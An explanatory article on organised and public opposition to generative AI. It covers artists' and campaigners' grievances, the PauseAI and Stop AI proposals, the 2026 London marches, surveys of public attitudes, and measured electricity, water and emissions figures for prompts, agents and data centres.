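# Public opposition to generative AI: grievances, campaigns and the labels put on critics

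## Generative AI and the people who object to it

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or code after learning patterns from large collections of existing material. The chatbot ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney are examples. Organised opposition became visible in 2022, when artists protested against image generators, and has since spread to screenwriters, musicians, newspapers, teachers, students and people who live near planned data centres. These critics have no common programme. *Anti-AI Explained* (Rumage, 2025) lists copyright violation, job loss, disinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons among their motives, and adds that people may object to how companies train and use AI without opposing the technology itself.

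### How companies train and run a model

A generative model starts out as a very large set of numbers with arbitrary values. To train it, a company gathers books, news articles, photographs, drawings, recordings and computer code. Much of this training data is copied automatically from public websites, a practice known as scraping. For a text model, a program has the model predict the next word in a passage, compares the prediction with the word the author wrote, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that word more likely. For many image models, the program instead adds random specks to a captioned picture and has the model estimate what to remove. After enough repetitions (trillions of words, for a large text model), the numbers capture a great deal about how people write or draw. That knowledge comes from the people who made the training data, few of whom the companies asked for permission.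 Getty Images, which licenses photographs, accuses one developer, Stability AI, of using more than 12 million of its pictures.

The trained model runs in a data centre, a building full of computers. Companies build the largest new data centres mainly to train and run AI models. Each user request requires a new calculation with the model's numbers, so the computing continues for as long as people use the model. The chips turn electricity into heat, which many centres remove by evaporating water.

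Most of the public grievances come from these two steps. Training needs other people's work, which raises questions of consent and payment. Training and running both need land, power and water, so they bring AI to towns whose residents may never have thought about it. A running model also cheaply produces things that people used to make for pay or learn by making, such as book covers, translations and school essays. This leads to fears of displacement (losing paid work because a machine, or a worker using one, does it instead) and de-skilling (losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the task). Both steps can affect an illustrator, whose old drawings were used to train the model and who now competes with its pictures for commissions.

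Other objections concern what people do with AI, such as faking videos or conducting police surveillance. The fear that AI could wipe out humanity is mainly about systems more capable than today's.

### From the artists' protests to the ballot

In 2022 the art-sharing site DeviantArt launched an image generator called DreamUp, and its users were angry that their pictures were used to train it. At first the site could use any work unless the owner opted out, but after complaints it excluded all users' art by default. When ArtStation, a portfolio site, began hosting AI-made images, its users flooded the site with an anti-AI emblem, which ArtStation took down. In January 2023 three artists brought a class action against Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt. That year Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike, partly over AI, and thousands of researchers and executives called for a pause in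 developing the most powerful AI systems.

The campaign group PauseAI also dates from 2023. Its UK director, Joseph Miller, told Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that two people came to its first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office. In 2024 more than 200 musicians signed an open letter against AI music generators, a group of authors sued the AI company Anthropic, and activists in the San Francisco Bay Area founded Stop AI. The first major US copyright ruling on AI training came in 2025 and was partly in Anthropic's favour. At the end of that year Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, set up the British campaign Pull the Plug, according to Transformer's report on its first march, *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*.

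That march took place in London in February 2026. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days. In November US voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Two more London marches followed, on 21 November and 5 December. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reported that by 2 December 22-year-old Elliot Callender had reached the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco.

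In 2022 the most visible critics were artists. By August 2026, according to Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026), the protests against data centres were the loudest, and they were often treated as if they were the whole resistance.

### Three questions that separate one critic from another

Guides to the debate usually sort it into factions. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices rather than two opposing sides, and Gage counts six factions in American politics, sorted by what they believe, who funds them and where they split. A map of that kind suits organisations with money and lobbyists. It is less help with ordinary critics, meaning people who object as residents, workers, artists, students, teachers or customers, and who may hold a firm view on one point and none on the rest. Three questions do more for them:

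- What do they object to? It may be all AI, generative AI, one company, or one use.
- On what grounds? A person may think the training was theft, fear for an income or a river, or resent having had no say.
- What do they want? Some want a ban, some want consent and payment, some want regulation, and some want only to be left alone.

A critic's answer to one question is a poor guide to their answers to the others. The New York Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, but Rumage notes that it has also sold a licence to Amazon for a reported $20 million a year or more. Its complaint is about particular companies that did not pay. Despite its name, the group Pull the Plug writes in *About Us*, "We are not against tech, nor are we anti-AI". It objects to control of AI by a handful of US companies, and it wants the British government to fund citizens' assemblies, in which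 ordinary people advised by experts would make binding decisions.

Three picture-book authors and illustrators joined the February march in London, one of them carrying a flag that had taken six hours to make and read "AI is the thief of everything". The flag's maker told Transformer that AI was scraping their community's work, regurgitating it and replacing them. Although the flag refers to AI in general, the complaint is about generative AI; software that reads X-rays neither copies picture-book artists' work nor replaces them. The objection is both to the use of artists' work without consent and to the threat to their livelihoods. Illustrators who share it may want different remedies. One might accept a fee and an opt-in rule, under which a company may train on a work only if its owner agrees. Another might refuse any fee and move to Cara, a portfolio site that promises to filter out AI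 images until regulation settles the ethical problems of the datasets.

A resident near a planned data centre may use a chatbot every day and have no opinion on copyright, but object to the building because it will draw on the local grid and water supply. This resident wants the council to refuse permission or declare a moratorium, a temporary official halt on approvals, and would be satisfied if the developer moved the project to another county. Other opponents would vote the same way at a public meeting but would still object after the move, because they see the building as part of an energy-hungry industry in the middle of a climate crisis.

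Teachers are the least clear-cut case because they may object for different reasons. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) mentions teachers among the marchers who feared for their livelihoods, and describes unease about systems introduced in schools before anyone had asked for them. This is a campaign's account of conversations at a march it supported, so it is good evidence that some people have these worries, but not of how many do. Other marchers told Transformer they feared for cognitive development. One teacher might therefore object only to pupils using a chatbot to write their essays, because they will not learn to write, and want a school rule against it while using the same program to draft letters to parents. A colleague might support the same rule for fear of losing their job.

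### PauseAI and Stop AI

Unlike the illustrator and the resident, PauseAI and Stop AI mainly aim to halt the development of AI more capable than humans. Many of their members are otherwise ordinary people. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who put a degree on hold to volunteer for PauseAI, believing that AI could end humanity within two years.

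Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, argues that an AI much cleverer than people could spread across the internet, invent weapons and manipulate people on a massive scale, and that nobody yet knows how to control one. PauseAI (2024) proposed a treaty among all members of the United Nations. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would have to approve large training runs and the release of the resulting models, and inspectors would check compliance by tracking chips, monitoring energy use and visiting data centres. The treaty would forbid training general systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, unless their safety could be guaranteed. If that proved impossible, the pause would become permanent. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would be exempt.

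The leading models of 2026 are far beyond GPT-4, so a limit meant to stop the next generation was passed several generations ago. PauseAI's British branch has since stated its demand more loosely. In a press release on the February march, PauseAI (2026) called for a global pause on research into the most advanced systems until people know how to build them safely. As a first step, it asked the heads of the leading companies to publicly support a pause.

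Stop AI considers a pause too weak. In a proposal it was circulating in 2025, the group demanded a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI more intelligent and more economically productive than any one human across all domains. It argues that no experiment could ever prove such a system would stay safe forever, so no promised benefit can justify the risk. Under the proposal, governments would destroy every existing model at or above the level of GPT-4 and disband the companies devoted to making them. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) explains that safety campaigners have traditionally worked from inside, with laboratories and think tanks, whereas Stop AI favours civil disobedience. The group rules out violence, but police have arrested members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.

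Stop AI says it does "not necessarily" want to ban all AI, but its proposal, as written, would come close. It would first outlaw any neural network (the kind of program behind nearly all current AI) whose training took more than 10^25 calculations, roughly its figure for GPT-4. It would then lower the cap to 10^12, a number of calculations that a single modern graphics chip performs in well under a second. Read literally, that cap would ban almost every useful neural network, including the specialised tools the group hopes to spare. The proposal compares the figure with the speed of a 2011 IBM computer, so it may confuse a total number of calculations with a rate per second.

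PauseAI and Stop AI differ more on generative AI than their names suggest. PauseAI's pause would leave today's image generators running, so it would not directly help illustrators. Stop AI would ban AI-generated images, video, audio and text outright, partly because it regards the training as theft from writers, actors and artists. It would also let any profession vote to keep an AI tool out of its work. PauseAI does list a ban on training with copyrighted material, but as one of two "other measures" that would slow AI down. Illustrators could support that ban for different reasons. Their alliance with PauseAI would last until the companies began paying for licences, which would satisfy many artists but would not address the fear of superhuman AI.

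### Where they have marched together

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug led a march through the King's Cross area of London, past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Transformer put the crowd at about 300 at its peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day, including a discussion afterwards. PauseAI called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. Transformer called it the biggest in the UK, but tiny compared with the city's other demonstrations. PauseAI's speakers talked about extinction. Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London, talked about the power of technology companies and hardly mentioned AI. One marcher, who said "I'm not a luddite", doubted that current models could do anything catastrophic and worried mainly that a later AI would cause extinction.

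Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, told the crowd that people with different concerns had all reached the same conclusion, to slow down. Lurken said present and future harms did not have to compete. One person in the crowd, the blogger sayyesdono, complained in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* that the speeches about AGI amounted to advertising for the industry, because they presented its products as transformative. This is a difficulty for the coalition, because speakers who warn that AI will soon outthink humanity are emphasizing how powerful it is, while several of the marchers Transformer met thought people mostly used it for frivolous things such as memes.

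In the autumn the two groups called separate marches. About 1,000 people joined PauseAI's march from near the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street on 21 November, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. Two weeks later hundreds walked between the same two points behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, names Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug as the organisers of the December march, while Murden (2026), in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, names only Pull the Plug. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* listed complaints about copyright, misinformation, privacy and data centres, though some placards at the march read "Stop AI before it stops us". People could sign up to walk with a climate, trade union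 or student bloc.

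## What surveys show about public opposition

Marches and lawsuits show the views of people who feel strongly enough to act. The main evidence about everyone else comes from opinion surveys, most of which ask about "AI" in general. Respondents may be thinking of a chatbot, facial recognition or a robot in a film, so the results describe attitudes to more than generative AI.

### The rise in concern since 2021

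Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked US adults every year since 2021 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026. Of these, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. In November 2021, 37% were more concerned.

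Nearly all of that rise took place in less than eight months. The share was 38% in December 2022 and 52% at the start of August 2023, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than two weeks before the December survey, so the rise coincided with chatbots becoming familiar, though this doesn't establish that they caused it. A change in the question's wording is a less likely cause. Pew's 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and opened with a short definition, but Pew had dropped both by December 2022, when the result was almost the same as the year before. Most of the newly worried seem to have come from people who had been equally concerned and excited. Between December 2022 and August 2023, that group shrank from 46% to 36%, and the excited group from 15% to 10%.

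The flat line since 2023 hides a good deal of movement. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the share who were more concerned than excited in each age group:

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
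| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Since 2023 concern has risen 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen 12 points among those aged 50 to 64, so the changes roughly cancel out in the national figure. In 2021 the youngest adults were the least worried group. Now only people aged 65 and over are more worried than they are, and the share of under-30s who are more excited than concerned has dropped from 25% to 11%. Margins of error are wider for single age groups than for the whole sample, but both trends have run for several years.

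Gallup and Bentley University's annual survey of Americans found a different overall trend but the same shift among young adults. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults who believe AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. In this age group, 41% now have no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly, up from 29% a year earlier.

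*Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports on a later Pew survey, of 5,273 adults in mid-October, that asked about particular effects. It found sharp rises in the share who expect AI to be bad for the environment and for schools over the next 20 years. Young adults drove both increases. People can evidently develop new grievances without changing their answer to the general question.

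### How the wording moves the result

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys for the research site Our World in Data and found that more people were negative about AI than positive in all five. Roser used only surveys that pick respondents at random and left out opt-in polls, which anyone can join. The two methods can give very different results. One opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth; when Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% did.

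The margin by which negative views of AI outnumber positive ones depends heavily on whether people can choose a middle answer. Gallup and Quinnipiac University both asked about the harm and good AI does. Gallup surveyed 3,270 adults online in May 2026 and let them answer that AI does equal amounts of each. 52% chose that answer, while 39% said more harm and 9% said more good. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone in March, and 55% said more harm, 34% said more good and about 11% gave any other response. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by more than four to one in Gallup's survey, but by only about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. The surveys also differed in month, method and exact wording, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many people who choose the middle answer would choose "more good" if they had to pick a side. Pew's ratio of concerned to excited, which is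 more than five to one, is probably partly due to its middle answer too.

Much smaller shares of people express strong feelings about AI. When the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,545 American adults in October 2026 for ABC News and the Washington Post, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

Answers also depend on which effect of AI a survey asks about. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a survey of 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026. Asked about the next ten years, 42% expected AI to affect the country badly, 17% expected it to do good, and 32% expected both equally. Yet 57% thought it would benefit medical research, compared with 22% for the creative arts and 14% for household utility costs.

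The most lopsided result was on the speed of AI development, which 64% of adults thought was too fast in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that the poll covered 2,140 adults and was published in October 2026. Another 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Answering "too fast" does not show that someone opposes the technology. People who would like AI to arrive later can give that answer, as can people who would rather it never arrived, and Ortutay and Sanders point out that even leaders of companies developing the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown.

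Eileen Yam, a researcher at Pew, told 80,000 Hours that on some questions about AI's effects, up to a fifth of respondents or slightly more choose "Not sure" when Pew offers that option. News reports tend to leave out these people and those in the middle. In *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers*, Landymore cited a Pew finding that only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect, and concluded that Americans were coming to "overwhelmingly loathe" it. But people who don't expect a positive effect may expect a mixed one or be unsure.

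### Who objects most

Women tend to be warier of AI than men. The University of Michigan's *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a study of 742 people in which women were significantly less likely than men to view AI positively, and nonbinary and transgender people were the most negative. Disabled people were also more negative than others, especially if they were neurodivergent or had mental health conditions. But Black participants were more positive than white ones, so belonging to a disadvantaged group does not by itself predict dislike of AI. In Britain, King's College London found that men, especially male undergraduates, were more excited than other people about what AI might do for them.

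The Michigan researchers suggest that some of this distrust comes from experience. They mention facial recognition that misclassifies transgender people, software that directs police patrols, and health care systems designed without disabled people in mind. The explanation is plausible, but none of these examples involves generative AI. A transgender respondent angry about a face scanner and a novelist angry about training data may give a pollster the same answer.

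Concern about AI used to be more common among Republicans and is now more common among Democrats. In Pew's surveys of 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, as Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) recounts. The parties were level in 2025, and in June 2026 the figures were 56% for Democrats and 49% for Republicans. The gap is much wider on other questions. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly, and in Annenberg's survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate it.

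One possible reason is that people answer questions about pace and regulation partly by judging the current government. President Trump has resisted a slowdown, so Republicans who are uneasy about AI may hesitate to criticize federal policy. That cannot be the whole explanation, because YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap on a question about risk, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. (YouGov uses an opt-in panel, the kind that Roser excluded.) However, Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control and protecting workers.

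### Differences between countries

Americans and Britons are more pessimistic about AI than people in most other countries. For its 2026 AI Monitor, Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services using AI made them excited and, separately, nervous. On average, 51% said excited and 50% said nervous. People could agree with both statements, and Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) notes that in many cases the same people felt both. Asians and Latin Americans were on average more excited, and Europeans and North Americans more nervous.

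Ipsos' *The British reserve* found that 62% of people in Britain were nervous about AI and 29% were excited, with excitement down eight percentage points in a year. Anxiety was also high in other English-speaking countries (the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand). Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that 35% of Americans called AI's current effect on society negative, 10% called it positive, and most called it mixed. Ipsos surveys people online, so in countries where many people are offline, its respondents tend to be more urban and better educated than the population. This may exaggerate the contrast between those countries and Europe and North America.

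*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study in which wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. Gallup called this the "Paradox of the Worried West". The pattern runs against the idea that people fear AI because they have not tried it. Ipsos attributes American pessimism to a general distrust of institutions and a belief that the economy favours the rich and powerful. That may be right, but rich countries differ from poorer ones in many ways, and comparing averages cannot show which difference matters. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports a 37-country survey that found a good deal of excitement alongside pessimism about jobs and inequality.

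### Why use and disapproval can rise together

The same puzzle appears within countries. *Americans and AI 2026*, by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), found that more Americans were using chatbots while opinion of AI tilted negative, even among younger adults. In Britain, Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues wrote *AI: the growing UK pushback* for King's College London and the research programme Responsible AI UK, using a Deltapoll survey of 2,055 UK adults from 12 to 15 June 2026. Generation Z, the youngest adults, were more likely than older people to use AI regularly, but also more likely to limit their use and to think that AI has more risks than benefits. Still, they were overwhelmingly confident that they could use it.

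People can use AI and still oppose it, partly because they judge a tool by what it does for them and AI in general by what they think it will do to everyone. In Ipsos's survey, 45% of British workers said AI had saved them time in the past year, but only 18% of Britons thought it would improve the national economy. A student, for example, may use a chatbot because the rest of the class does and still believe that the whole class would learn more without it.

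Some people also use AI reluctantly. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 70% of those surveyed thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. Half of Britons told Ipsos that they use AI tools they do not fully trust. Regular use gives people more chances to notice what they dislike. McClain and Park report that Americans under 30, most of whom use chatbots, are as likely to say these tools hurt their creativity as to say they help it.

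The Oxford Internet Institute describes British polling by the Tony Blair Institute and Ipsos in which regular users were more trusting and optimistic about AI than other people, and tended to be younger, male and better paid. This is consistent with the trend of use and disapproval rising together. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 40 use chatbots, and 10 of these users and 30 of the 60 non-users disapprove of AI. Two years later, 60 people use chatbots, and 25 of them disapprove, as do 25 of the 40 non-users. Users are more favourable than non-users at both dates, but total disapproval has risen from 40 to 50. A company that expects wider use to win people over is relying on the difference between users and non-users, which can persist while both groups become less favourable.

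### Concern, non-use and opposition

The King's survey found that 42% of UK adults deliberately limit how much AI they use. It also found that 52% think AI has more risks than benefits, up from 48% in October 2023, while the share who see more benefits than risks fell from 38% to 34%. Neither figure is a count of opponents, and together they don't show that roughly half the country forms a single "anti-AI" public.

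The totals do not support that, because they don't show how many people do both. Of every 100 adults, 42 limit their use and 52 see more risks. Those 52 could all be among the 58 who don't limit their use, or they could include all 42 who do, so the overlap could be anywhere from 0% to 42%. If the two answers were unrelated, it would be about 22% (0.42 × 0.52). The share who do at least one of the two is also uncertain and could be anywhere from 52% to 94%.

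King's College London reports that some of the people who limit their use of AI are positive about it. Generation Z is higher on both measures, which hints that the two often go together, but a pattern across age groups does not prove that the same individuals account for both. Even the exact overlap would not be a count of opponents, because people can limit their use without opposing AI. The most common reason for doing so, chosen by 29%, was concern about data privacy, security and compliance, followed by a preference for working the way they already do, at 22%. An accountant who keeps clients' records out of a chatbot and worries about fraud would be in both the 42% and the 52%, but might be quite content with a secure version. Devlin, a co-author of the report, said that attitudes "are not split between a clear 'pro' and 'anti' AI".

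Non-use is separate from concern. Pew found in 2026 that 51% of US adults did not use chatbots, and The Next Web (2026) reports that 60% of these non-users, or about 31% of all adults, cited lack of interest. Only some non-users deliberately refuse to use chatbots. People can lack interest in chatbots without wanting to stop others from using them.

People who want AI regulated are not necessarily hostile to it. In Annenberg's survey, 65% of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 43% of those who expected AI's impact to be very positive.

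General attitude surveys seldom ask about active opposition, such as marching, suing, boycotting or voting. The largest of the London marches drew only about 1,000 people, so most people who were worried about AI did not attend. Conversely, in Annenberg's survey, 49% opposed new data centres in their area and 42% thought AI would be bad for the country, so at least 7% opposed the data centres without sharing that view.

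## Electricity, water and emissions: what critics claim and what is measured

The Americans who told Pew that AI would be bad for the environment may have meant different things. Some people object to the energy and water used for each prompt (a request typed into a chatbot), and others to the total used by all data centres. Residents near a planned site tend to worry about the local grid and water supply, and many people blame data centres for higher electricity bills. These claims need different evidence. For example, the tiny footprint of one prompt doesn't show whether a town with a low reservoir can supply a data centre.

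### One prompt

Google has published the most detailed company figures, for its chatbot Gemini. It estimates that the median text prompt uses 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, and emits 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent. Crownhart (2025), in *In a first, Google has released data*, called this the most transparent estimate yet from a big AI company. Two months earlier, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh in a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that Altman gave no query length, hardware or mix of models.

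Researchers outside AI companies have to estimate a model's energy use by running it themselves or calculating from the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it processes. According to *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, some estimates are 4 to 20 times too high because they ignore basic efficiencies of a commercial service, such as processing many users' requests together.

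Google's figure covers answering the prompt but not training the model, an omission that ITPro's *Google boasts that a single Gemini prompt uses roughly the same energy* criticises. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, adds a share of the energy used to develop the model. Companies use far more computing for experiments and abandoned models than for the final training run. With that share included, a 100-word message to a free chatbot takes about 0.6 Wh, less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds.

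If each prompt uses an illustrative 0.3 Wh, twenty prompts a day use about 2.2 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year (20 × 0.3 × 365 = 2,190 Wh). At Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 Wh per prompt, the total is 4.4 kWh, about 0.04% of the electricity an average American household uses in a year.

The kind of task matters much more than which of those two figures is used. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that video generation, long reasoning and agent tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text reply. A still image should take far less energy than a video, which consists of many images. Google's figure covers only text, so it can't be used to estimate the energy used for either.

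An agent is a program that uses a model to plan a job, carry it out and check the results, calling the model many times for each request. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather measured his own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Over eight weeks in 2026, he typed 1,138 prompts. They led to more than 14,000 calls to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of those tokens were earlier material that the agent reread at each step.

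Anthropic does not publish the energy used per token, so Hausfather applied three published methods to the token counts. The totals ranged from roughly 70 to 330 kWh, with a best estimate of 170 kWh, or about 150 Wh per prompt. Hausfather is a heavy user and ran large data analyses. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) also used personal session records and estimated a median session at about 41 Wh, compared with about 600 Wh for Hausfather's.

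Hausfather also typed about twenty prompts a day, so a direct comparison is possible. The video row uses an assumed 500 times the illustrative 0.3 Wh, which is within the IEA's range.

| Use | Energy each time | Energy in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 text prompts a day, illustrative | 0.3 Wh | 2.2 kWh |
| 20 text prompts a day, with a share of development | 0.6 Wh | 4.4 kWh |
| 1 video a day | 150 Wh | 55 kWh |
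| 20 agent prompts a day, Hausfather's use | 150 Wh | 1,100 kWh |
| A 100-megawatt data centre at full load | – | 876,000,000 kWh |

The last row, 876 gigawatt-hours, is 100 megawatts multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year. That would cover twenty text prompts a day, at 0.6 Wh each, for 200 million people, but agent use at Hausfather's rate for only about 800,000. It would also cover all the electricity used by about 83,000 American households. One person's chatbot use can therefore be trivial even though the data centre's total use is enormous.

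### All data centres together

The most thorough estimate of data centers' electricity use in the United States is by Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They start from sales of servers and chips, estimate how many are still running, multiply by the average power each one draws, and add cooling and other overheads. They estimate that data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, which was 4.7% of the country's electricity. For 2030 they project 649 TWh, or 11.8%, within a range of 521 to 843 TWh.

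That range is wide partly because nobody outside the companies knows how heavily the servers are used. If AI servers that answer users' requests were busy 30% of the time in 2030 instead of 20%, and drew more power when idle, the projection would rise by a fifth. The estimate excludes cryptocurrency mining but includes banking, email and video streaming as well as AI, so critics who attribute the whole total to generative AI overstate its share. Ostrovsky estimates that AI alone uses a few per cent of American electricity, less than lighting does.

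The IEA expects data centres' electricity consumption worldwide to grow from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, when it would be around 3% of global demand. Consumption at sites that specialise in AI grew by 50% in 2025. In the United States, data centres accounted for about half of that year's increase in electricity use, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. Data centres can therefore account for a large share of the growth in electricity demand even when they are a small share of the total.

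Simple chat accounts for little of the electricity data centres use. The IEA calculates that if AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres consume.

### Emissions, on average and at the margin

Ostrovsky cites an IEA estimate that data centres cause less than 1% of global carbon dioxide emissions. The IEA projects that their emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, which would be about 2% of global emissions from electricity.

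To estimate the emissions from electricity use, researchers have to choose between an average and a marginal figure. The average is a grid's total emissions divided by all the electricity it supplies. The marginal figure is the emissions added by each extra kWh of demand. On a hypothetical grid, wind and nuclear plants supply 60% of the power without emissions, and gas plants supply the other 40% at 400 grams per kWh. The average is 160 grams per kWh. But the wind and nuclear plants already run as much as they can, so gas plants supply all the power for a new data centre, and the marginal figure is 400 grams per kWh.

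Over several years, a data centre's marginal emissions depend on what companies build to meet the new demand. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, call this the "build margin", as opposed to the "operating margin" of existing plants. Marginal emissions could be close to zero if the data centre leads to wind farms that nobody would otherwise have built, but they stay high if it leads to gas turbines.

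In *Powering Intelligence*, Blanford, Wilson and colleagues expect gas to dominate the extra electricity supply for US data centres under their reference policies. Hausfather reports that gas makes up nearly three quarters of the generation planned on data-centre sites themselves. At the US average of 341 grams per kWh, which Hausfather used, a 100-megawatt site running at full load would cause about 300,000 tonnes of emissions a year. This estimate is probably too low for a new site, given the expected reliance on gas.

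Companies can report lower emissions by buying clean power under contract. Google calculates that its 2025 footprint would have been five times larger without such contracts and its investments in efficiency, according to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*. Contracts can finance wind and solar farms, but they do not show which power stations were running when the data centre needed electricity. They also do little to reduce emissions from the factories that make the chips. Google's supply-chain emissions rose 25%, according to PPC Land's *Google cuts operational emissions 2% as AI supply chain emissions rise*.

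Supporters of AI reply that it can also cut emissions. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035 if companies adopted them widely. The campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026) examined prominent claims of this kind and found that most concern traditional rather than generative AI. Ostrovsky largely agrees, though generative models might also contribute by speeding up research. Savings from traditional AI, such as more efficient heating in buildings, are therefore a weak defence of generative tools such as video generators.

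### One town's grid and water

Data centres can use a much larger share of electricity in some areas than they do nationally. In Virginia they use more than 20%, and Blanford and colleagues project 39% to 57% by 2030. A town needs to know how much power a site will draw at the busiest hour and whether the local lines and substations can carry it, neither of which can be worked out from an annual total.

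Developers' announcements are also a poor guide to electricity use. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use only about half the capacity of their grid connections on average, because they keep a large reserve. A "100-megawatt" project may therefore use closer to 440 gigawatt-hours a year than the 876 it would use at full capacity. The utility still has to plan for peak demand, and the IEA notes that an AI site's demand can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second.

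New power supplies also take longer to build than data centres. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) compared counties from 2010 to 2024 and found a construction lag of three years after the first data centre. Some developers avoid the wait by installing their own gas turbines. Elon Musk's company xAI did so at its Colossus 1 site in Memphis, reportedly without pollution controls. Ostrovsky cites an analysis by University of Tennessee researchers which found that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods, a local harm that does not depend on AI's share of global emissions.

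Data centres consume water directly when they evaporate it for cooling. They also consume it indirectly through their electricity use, because many power stations evaporate water for cooling and hydroelectric reservoirs lose it from their surface. Google's figure for one prompt covers only direct consumption. According to *Google study directly measures electricity, water use and greenhouse emissions*, the company measured the water entering its data centres, subtracted what they returned, and arrived at 1.15 litres per kWh, which it multiplied by the energy per prompt. If, for illustration, the power stations supplying a site evaporated another 2 litres per kWh, the water consumed for a 0.24 Wh prompt would rise from 0.26 to about 0.74 millilitres.

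At Google's rate, a 100-megawatt site at full load would consume about a billion litres a year, or 2.8 million litres a day, roughly the domestic use of 9,000 people at 300 litres each. This would have little effect on a city on a large river but might matter to a small town that relies on a shrinking aquifer, especially in hot weather, when evaporative cooling, gardens and farms all need the most water.

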